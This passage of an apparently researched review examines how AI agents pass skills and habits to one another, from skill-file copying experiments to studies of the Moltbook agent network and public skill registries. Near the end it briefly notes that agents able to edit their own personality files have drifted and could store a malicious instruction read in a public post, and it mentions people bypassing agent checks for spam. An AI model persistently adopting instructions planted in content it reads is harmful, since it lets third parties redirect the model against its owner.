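| Average accuracy over the run | +0.19 | +1.31 |
| Final accuracy | −0.58 | +0.95 |
| Accuracy at equal cost | +0.14 | +0.98 |

The difference between social and solo populations at equal token use was not statistically significant for either model. GLM's social populations improved sooner, but its solo populations had largely caught up by the end. GPT-OSS's social populations used about a third fewer tokens than its solo populations, partly because the experiment required agents to test every revision on 100 questions but did not require a test for copies.

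Copying did better when the researchers controlled its timing. They had each agent observe peers exactly four times, either within the first ten rounds or spread over the run. GLM populations with spread-out observations finished 2.4 points above those with early ones and 3.0 points above solo populations, with standard errors of 0.5 and 1.1. By waiting, the agents gave their peers time to write something worth copying: 96% of the spread-out copies differed from the original file, compared with 79% of the early ones. Left to themselves, GLM agents had done most of their observing early. (This test compares populations after the same number of rounds, not at equal cost.)

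### Five founders, one survivor

Skills passed from agent to agent and changed along the way. At the end of the run, 83% of the skills in use in GPT-OSS's social populations, and 57% in GLM's, had been revised by one agent, copied by another, and then revised again. The 83% is based on little data. Its standard error of 16.7 points over six populations is possible only if all five skills had this history in five populations and none did in the sixth.

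With copying, several authors contributed to these histories of revisions, but the histories were no longer than those of solo agents. The final skills were on average 3.5 revisions away from the original file for GPT-OSS and 5.6 for GLM, compared with 3.7 and 5.7 in the solo populations.

Social populations also ended with fewer lineages, where a lineage is every skill descended from one agent's first revision of the shared original. GPT-OSS's social populations ended with one lineage and its solo populations with 4.83 on average. The figures for GLM were 2.33 and 5. The solo numbers follow almost entirely from the design, because five agents that cannot copy each other will keep five lineages unless one of them is still using the original file.

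A population can lose lineages without ending up any better than agents working alone. Suppose that five agents' first revisions score 70%, 71%, 72%, 73% and 74%, and that every agent copies the best one. The average rises from 72% to 74% in one round, and one lineage remains. Five solo agents would each keep improving their own file. If no skill file can get this model above 76%, both groups may end at 76%, but the social group would get there sooner and with one lineage instead of five. A good idea in one of the other four files would then be out of use, although an agent that still has the old file in its library could bring it back.

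The same loss can happen when all five files are equally good. Suppose that one agent at a time replaces its file with a random peer's. The first copy always removes a lineage, because the copier gives up the only file in its lineage. On average, it takes six copies to reduce the five lineages to two, and 16 to reduce them to one. Each GPT-OSS population made about 88 observations. If half of them led an agent to switch files, chance alone would leave a single lineage in about 98% of populations. GLM populations made about 20 observations, and six switches would leave 2.2 lineages on average, close to the 2.33 that the researchers found. The lineage counts are therefore not evidence that better skills replaced worse ones.

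Telling selection from drift requires knowing how many lineages would survive if payoffs played no part. Pilgrim and colleagues have this comparison for their arithmetic markets, each of which started with 20 founding prompts. With random replacement, 6.7 founding lineages survived on average. Only 1.3 survived in the market that charged for tokens, which replaced agents equally often, so selection must have caused the difference. The market with fines replaced agents much less often, and random replacement at that slower rate would have left about ten lineages. It kept 5.1, so selection was at work there too.

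A similar control for skill files would show agents shuffled scores for their peers' skills. Another test would start several populations from the same five first revisions. Under selection, the same revision should keep winning, while under drift the winner should vary between runs. If the revision that did best on new questions won at least four of six runs, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since the probability of that result under drift is below 2%.

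Skills could also spread because of where their owners appear in a list. Both models directed much of their attention to the peers listed first, and the peers they chose had scored barely better than the others available. Because the order never changed, Jha and colleagues cannot tell whether the models preferred those particular peers or just picked from the top of the list. Either way, the choice of whom to copy shows little payoff bias. Payoffs may still have influenced which skill an agent later chose to use from its library.

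The researchers also let algorithms decide whether each agent revised its own skill or copied a peer's, and which peer it copied. Whether the algorithm favoured high-scoring peers or chose at random, populations used 76% to 78% fewer learning tokens than a solo system run by OpenEvolve and finished within about one point of its accuracy. Favouring high scorers, known as payoff-biased copying, had no clear advantage over random choice, possibly because copying had already made the peers' scores nearly equal.

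### One library for many users

A central library avoids some of these problems by collecting everyone's experience in one place. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Alibaba. During the day, it records what each user's agent does, including failed steps. At night, another language-model agent sorts these sessions by the skill they used, compares successes with failures, and proposes revised or new skills. The system then runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and a model compares the results. If the new version does better, all the agents receive it the next morning.

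In a six-day trial with eight simulated users, scores rose in all four types of task that the researchers report.

| Type of task | Day 1 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.6% |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% |
| Safety | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Better skills seem to have produced only part of these gains. In the nightly records, the whole eight-point rise in safety and the last 4.6 points in search came after nights on which no skill changed. On those nights, the system retested the same library and kept the higher score. When a system keeps only its best score so far, random variation between tests will make an unchanged library appear to improve. For example, if a library's true score is 30% and single tests vary with a standard deviation of four points, the best of six tests will average about 35%. The other gains followed a new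 or rewritten skill, one in each of the remaining types of task.

Ma and colleagues also ran a smaller test, in which one round of skill revision raised the average score on three tasks from 30% to 73%. The largest gain was in saving a report, where the score rose from 28% to 100% once the skill included details the agent had lacked, such as the output path or format.

All eight agents read the same library, so old and new versions of a skill compete only in the nightly test, never for a share of the agents. Every user gets the version that wins on the test tasks, even though it could be worse for a user with unusual needs.

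### Solutions trained into weights

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) also trains the agents' weights on the solutions they share. The title refers to the idea that human culture, like a ratchet, keeps each improvement so that the next can build on it. Four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters solve generated problems. A solution can enter the shared memory only if every other agent judges it correct. The agents then rank the approved solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the memory keeps the best. Once 1,024 approved solutions have accumulated, each model trains on them.

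The models' average scores on four benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points. Zhuang then removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Models before any training | 41.5% |
| Full system | 54.8% |
| Without the unanimous check | 37.8% |
| Without training into weights | 45.5% |
| Without shared memory | 49.6% |

When the models shared solutions without the check to filter them, they ended up worse than they had started. Without weight updates, the system kept only 4.0 of its 13.3 points of improvement.

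The agents would keep most of what they learn this way even if the shared memory were wiped. But the filter relies on agreement among peers rather than payoff, so an error that all four models share would pass it. All the models also train on the same solutions, which Zhuang warns could make them more alike. Mixed groups improved faster than groups of similar models, so this loss of variety could slow later progress.

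### What a successor does not receive

A finished text can leave out much of what its author knew. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents at 181 points in 75 software tasks and had other agents take over. Every successor received the files as the first agent had left them, and some also received a full log of that agent's work or a written note.

A successor agent based on the model Qwen needed a median of 99 steps when it had only the first agent's files, 41 when it also had the log, and 53 to 55 when it also had a note. Across three successor models, logs and notes cut the number of steps by 20% to 59%. They had less effect on the success rate, which for Qwen rose from 46% to between 51% and 53%. The files show what the first agent changed, but not why it made those changes or which attempts failed. An agent that copies only a peer's skill file lacks much the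 same information.

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured how much knowledge survives a series of handovers. The experiment used 56 small text worlds with hidden rules, such as needing to set two dials correctly before finishing a timed operation. One agent played each world eight times and remembered everything. In a parallel chain, eight agents each played once and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. A note that long can hold all the rules, and agents given a correct statement of them nearly always succeeded.

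All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. The chain's eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did after two and a half to four games. Between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience was not passed down the chain.

Liu then changed one part of the handover at a time. New agents that received the complete record of earlier games did about as well as the agent that had played them, so the loss did not come from changing the agent. In another version, each agent still played from a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the full record instead of only the previous note and one game. Over all 56 worlds, this recovered about 60% of the loss for gpt-6.1-sol, so most of the loss came from repeatedly summarizing earlier summaries.

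The chains mostly preserved what an agent had already worked out. A fact that gpt-6.1-sol stated correctly in one note was still correct in the next note 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. When a rule takes several games to see, agents leave out the early clues because they look unimportant, so the later agent that needs them never receives them. Skill files can lose information in a similar way when an agent revises a copy without seeing the failures that shaped it. SkillClaw reduces that risk by using records of the sessions themselves to revise skills.

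Newcomers do better when they can see the evidence. In *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents treated a fictional alien. One agent could see the symptoms, the other could look up the remedies, and every character they sent used up time. Strong models invented a terse private language in discussions between rounds. Newcomers learned it from earlier messages and actions without seeing those discussions, and so did some weaker models that had failed to invent their own language. Each message appeared with the action it led to, so a newcomer could work out its meaning without a definition.

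Written texts can also accumulate when no score decides which ones spread. In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents with limited lifespans gather food, reproduce and write texts that remain after they die. Later agents build on these texts, forming branching lineages. A text may spread because it helps its readers survive, or because it is easy to find or pleasant to extend, and the branching alone does not show which.

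### Which conditions each design meets

All the designs below store something that outlasts an episode and changes what agents do. They differ in how it passes between agents, whether payoffs affect what gets passed on, and how much of it survives.

| Design | How learning passes on | Role of payoff | What the copy keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-file populations | Agents copy from peers they choose | Little in the choice of peer, possibly more in the choice of skill | The exact text, without the experience behind it |
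| SkillClaw | Every agent receives the same library | A noisy nightly test decides | The exact text |
| The ratchet system | Every model trains on the same solutions | None directly; peers judge correctness and clarity | Whatever training absorbs |
| Chains of notes | Each agent writes to one successor | None | Most conclusions, but few unexplained clues |

The skill-file populations come closest to imitation dynamics, because their agents copy between separate libraries. It has not yet been proven that higher payoffs drive the changes. Once only one lineage is left, agents can imitate only its variants, so any larger change has to come from an agent that revises its file or goes back to an old one.

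## Observations of agents in public use

The researchers in the skill-file experiments logged every copy. Nobody keeps such a log for the far larger number of agents in public use. The largest group that researchers have studied is on Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026. AI agents post, comment and vote there in topic-based communities, and their human owners are supposed to only watch.

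Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. They use Moltbook through a skill file. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes the file's instructions, which are to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and follow it by looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

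Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The newsletter FutureParty reported that users could stay for the time being. The site was still running that spring, when Wilson, Dang and colleagues put thirteen agents on it for a week for *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026). They give its size as just over 200,000 human-verified agents. Roughly 2.8 million agents were registered by the time of the sale, but TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* notes that far fewer were active.

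### Drift, feedback, partners and leaders

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked whether taking part changes how agents write. Their data run from the launch to 8 February. They report about 2.6 million registered agents, but only 38,830 (about 1.5%) appear as authors of posts. To measure how much posts differed in meaning, they turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

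The researchers measured drift by comparing the average of each agent's earlier posts with the average of its later ones, for every agent with at least ten posts. Most agents moved modestly, and the busiest moved least, though averages over many posts are less noisy, which would also make busy agents look steadier. The agents did not move in a common direction or towards the platform's average post.

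The feedback test takes ten consecutive posts by one agent and picks out the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest. If votes guide the agent, its next ten posts should be closer to the popular three and further from the unpopular three. The score is

NP = Δ_bottom − Δ_top

where Δ_bottom is the change in distance from the unpopular posts and Δ_top is the change in distance from the popular ones. If the distance from the popular posts falls by 0.05 and the distance from the unpopular ones rises by 0.02, the score is 0.07. The actual scores clustered around zero, and shuffling the votes at random gave almost the same distribution.

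To test whether partners influence an agent, the researchers compared the 20 posts it wrote before commenting on someone's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on, and random posts from the same day gave much the same result. The test covers only a very prolific minority of agents, because it requires at least 40 posts in under two weeks.

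To look for leaders, the researchers mapped who commented on whom each day and ranked agents by PageRank, which gives more weight to attention from agents that also receive a lot of attention. The share held by the top ten fell sharply after the first few days, and different agents ranked first on different days. The researchers also published 45 posts asking for accounts to follow or posts to read. Fifteen received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. The lack of comments on the other 30 is weak evidence that the agents had no leaders, because about 60% of all posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' forty days of data received no comments either.

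These tests mostly track what agents write about, but a strategy is a rule for responding. An agent that learned to answer only those who answer it would have changed its strategy, even if its topics stayed the same. Topics might also change every day under one fixed rule, such as "comment on whatever is newest". The results therefore fit the fixed-map argument but do not test it directly.

### Was shared memory missing?

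Li and colleagues attribute the lack of stable leaders and consensus to the absence of a shared social memory. This is a conjecture, because they did not vary memory. When they compare platforms, they say Moltbook's agents have individual memory, which suggests that individual memory alone was not enough to produce stable leaders or consensus. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, describe the same agents as having no memory that lasts from one session to the next.

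OpenClaw's default files suggest how both descriptions could arise. Each agent has a folder of text files, including one for memories, and default instructions to read and update them. But the Moltbook routine that Zerhoudi and colleagues quote tells the agent to save only the time of its last visit. An agent that saves only that has storage but records nothing in it about the other agents.

Moltbook also kept a shared record of old posts and their scores. In Young's model, newcomers who sample such a record can sustain a convention, but Moltbook's agents mostly looked at new posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts rather than mentions, direct messages or trending content. The missing step may therefore have been retrieving old posts, since they were already stored.

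Wilson and colleagues varied memory in four of their thirteen agents. Two kept their session logs, and two had their files wiped each session and were told to treat every session as a fresh start. Within each pair, one agent acted freely and the other had to check its actions first.

| | Memory kept | Files wiped |
|---|---|---|
| Acts freely | 89 words per message, 8 communities | 66 words, 5 communities |
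| Checks actions first | 85 words per message, 4 communities | 93 words, 11 communities |

Wilson and colleagues suggest that the agent in the bottom right explored widely because it had no memory to tie it to familiar communities. But the other agent without memory visited only five communities. With one agent in each cell, chance could account for either number. OpenClaw also keeps one session open across an agent's visits, so some earlier text may have stayed in the context after the files were gone. Neither message length nor the number of communities visited can show whether an agent learned anything from its peers.

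A direct test would be to give a random half of the agents a digest of which posts and accounts had done well, and check whether their later posts changed more than those of the other half.

### Votes and checklists

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reach the opposite conclusion about feedback. They studied 9,214 agents with a written persona and at least three posts, and compared each agent's posts before and after its most upvoted one. After that post, 71% of the agents wrote content less similar to their persona, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. They interpret this as a response to social reward.

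The comparison has no control group, and similarity to the persona was falling anyway. Among agents active for at least a week, it dropped from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh, so a split at an arbitrary date might also show a decline. Near-identical posts for mbc-20, a system for trading tokens on Moltbook, also made up 57% of all posts in the data, and they have little to do with anyone's persona. If they came after an agent's best post more often than before it, they would lower the similarity on their own.

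Feng and colleagues also report that agents with high karma (a running total of approval) posted more after their best post than agents with less. But an agent that keeps posting has more chances to collect votes, so the additional posts could have caused the higher karma.

The test by Li and colleagues has a control, but its null result is weak too. In the forty days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, 54% of posts received no upvotes. At that rate, about five posts in a window of ten would tie at zero, and the three least popular would be picked arbitrarily from among them. Moltbook's checklist also did not tell agents to look for replies to their own posts until about 1 March, three weeks after the data end, so many agents may never have had the feedback in their context.

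Votes were a poor measure of success. A post's upvotes had almost no correlation with its length (0.06), 97% of comments received no upvotes, and the agent with the most karma had written four posts.

The checklist seems to have had more effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of Moltbook's instruction files and compared activity before and after six changes. One new version included an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Another change limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their first-day actions fell by 88%, though a server-enforced limit would have this effect whatever the agents read. Every example in the files used "general" as the community to post in, and 63% of posts went there.

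These are simple before-and-after comparisons, and activity swung widely throughout. Daily posts had risen by 160% in the week before the new checklist, so even after falling 48% they were above their late February level. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents obey hard limits and ignore soft guidance until it becomes a step in the checklist. But they credit the largest fall to the sentence about posting less, which is soft guidance.

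The checklist is a shared store, so a new version changes the strategy of every agent that follows it at its next visit.

### Human steering

Owners can steer their agents by writing their personality files, prompting them to post, or posting in their place. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook agents as closer to programmable personas than independent actors, and reports that people bypassed the agent checks to run spam campaigns. In the field experiment by Wilson and colleagues, changing only the personality file raised average message length from 9 words to 261.

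A security breach in the first week revealed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million claimed agents, an average of 88 per account. One person's decision could therefore look like a trend among dozens of agents.

Li tried to separate steered agents from autonomous ones by the timing of their posts. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post irregularly. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classifies the 15.3% with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a coefficient above 1 as human-influenced.

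Li's method probably undercounts autonomous agents. Suppose an agent visits at fixed intervals and posts on each visit with probability p. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half of its visits scores 0.71, and it would have to post on more than three-quarters of them to score below 0.5. Changing the interval between visits can also raise the score. On 5 February, within the two weeks Li studied, Moltbook shortened the recommended interval from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent with ten gaps of four hours followed by forty gaps of half an hour scores 1.17, so Li's method would class it as human-influenced even if no human had intervened. By contrast, Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents and interpreted it as a sign of automated scripts.

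Li found some independent support in a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular posting rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall. This links irregular posting to attentive owners, though those owners may not have dictated the posts. Li also traced six phenomena that had made headlines, such as a religion about crustaceans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

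The flood of mbc-20 posts is the closest example on Moltbook of a behaviour that spread because it was rewarded. On 9 February agents published 356,389 of these posts, 96% of the day's total, each containing a short piece of code for the token system. An agent could have seen others claiming tokens and copied the code, but an owner who wanted tokens could equally have told 88 agents to post it. The post count can't be used to tell which happened, and it overstates the number of agents involved because one agent can post many times.

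### Public skill registries

Agents on Moltbook mostly exchange remarks. They can copy whole procedures from skill registries, which are public libraries of skill files that people and agents can install. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) lists over 40,000 skills on ClawHub, 90,000 on Skills.sh and 700,000 on SkillsMP.

People write many of these files to record how they do a job, and automatic pipelines produce others. *SkillNet* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry of over 600,000 skills that accepts contributions, collects files from the internet, and uses language models to write new skills from code repositories, documents and records of agents' work. A large registry therefore doesn't show that many agents are passing on what they have learned.

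SkillNet removes duplicates by comparing folder structures and a digital fingerprint of each skill's text, which erases evidence of exact copying. A copy with one edited sentence has a new fingerprint and could count as a separate skill, in which case the total would overstate how many different ideas the registry holds.

To guide the choice among skills, SkillNet grades each one as good, average or poor on safety, completeness, executability, ease of maintenance and cost. A language model does most of the grading, and SkillNet also runs skills that contain code in an isolated environment. These grades can help users avoid broken files, but they don't measure how well a skill worked for the people who installed it. Liang and colleagues report that agents with access to SkillNet earned 40% higher rewards in three simulated environments, but this result is for the library as a whole, so users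 can't use it to decide which of two similar skills is better.

Download counts are a poor measure of payoff because users download a skill before they see any result. Suppose 1,000 people install a skill that works 60% of the time and 100 install one that works 80% of the time, and each person keeps the skill only if their first task succeeds. The first skill then has 600 remaining users and the second has 80. Someone who chooses the more popular skill will pick the worse one, whether popularity is measured by downloads or by remaining users. The share of users who kept each skill, 60% against 80%, does reflect payoff, and a registry that published it would bring its users closer to payoff-biased copying. Copying the most downloaded skill is conformity, and it can preserve an early lead that arose by chance, much as lineages disappeared by chance in the skill-file populations.

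Promotion can further distort popularity. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 971,325 links on Moltbook, and 48% of them led to ClawHub. Most links on the site appeared in comments, in a pattern they identify as automated spam. The three busiest accounts posted under 4% of all links, so the promotion was spread across many accounts, though a few people could have run many of them.

### Private memory by default

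In OpenClaw, memory is on by default, and each agent has its own. The agent reads in its standard personality file that it wakes up fresh each session and persists through its files. These files are stored in the agent's own folder. When a session outgrows the context window, the program replaces older text with a summary, so a lesson the agent never wrote down can be lost before any reset.

Systems that serve several people from one installation must keep each user's memories separate. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for personal agents in which each task starts with a fresh context and the program loads selected memories into it. The researchers treat any leak of memory between users as both a fault and a security failure.

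Privacy of this kind rules out the simplest form of imitation, in which one agent reads another's strategy file. What an agent has learned can still reach others through a public post, a published skill or a person who passes it on, but the receiving agent then has to store it. Wilson and colleagues did not let the agents in their experiment edit their own personality files, and they note documented cases of agents whose personality drifted after gaining that permission. An agent with the permission could adopt a peer's tactic from Moltbook and keep it by writing it into the file it loads at every session. It could also pick up a malicious instruction this way.

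### Four causes of a common behaviour

When many public agents start doing the same thing, copying is only one possible reason.

| Cause | Which agents change | When they change |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Those that have read earlier examples | After reading them, so slowly at first |
| A common model | Those on the same model, including any that have seen no examples | When they meet the same situation |
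| Common instructions | Those that load the same file | The next time they load it |
| A model update | Those whose model has changed | When the new version takes over |

Changing an agent's model can greatly change the length of its messages. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 92 words per message, while one on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same files averaged 216. If many owners switched from the first model to the second in the same week, messages on Moltbook would become much longer even if no agent had learned from another.

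Public data rarely identify the cause of agents' behaviour, because they show what each agent posted and when, but not which model it ran on, which instructions it had loaded or what it had read. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the behaviours that persisted through all six instruction changes, such as similar vocabulary across communities, to the underlying models. OpenClaw's default personality file could explain them equally well, since many agents may share it and Moltbook's changes did not alter it. The study that used a model of copying to reproduce the mix of usernames on a public wiki has a similar weakness, because agents built on the same language model may produce similar names independently.

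The causes can also combine. A new checklist may prompt a few agents to write a certain kind of post, other agents may copy them, and a shared model may make all of them likely to respond in the same way. A platform could isolate the effect of copying by showing a post to a random half of the agents that would otherwise have seen it. Models, instructions and updates would be the same on average in both halves, so any later difference in behaviour would come from reading the post.
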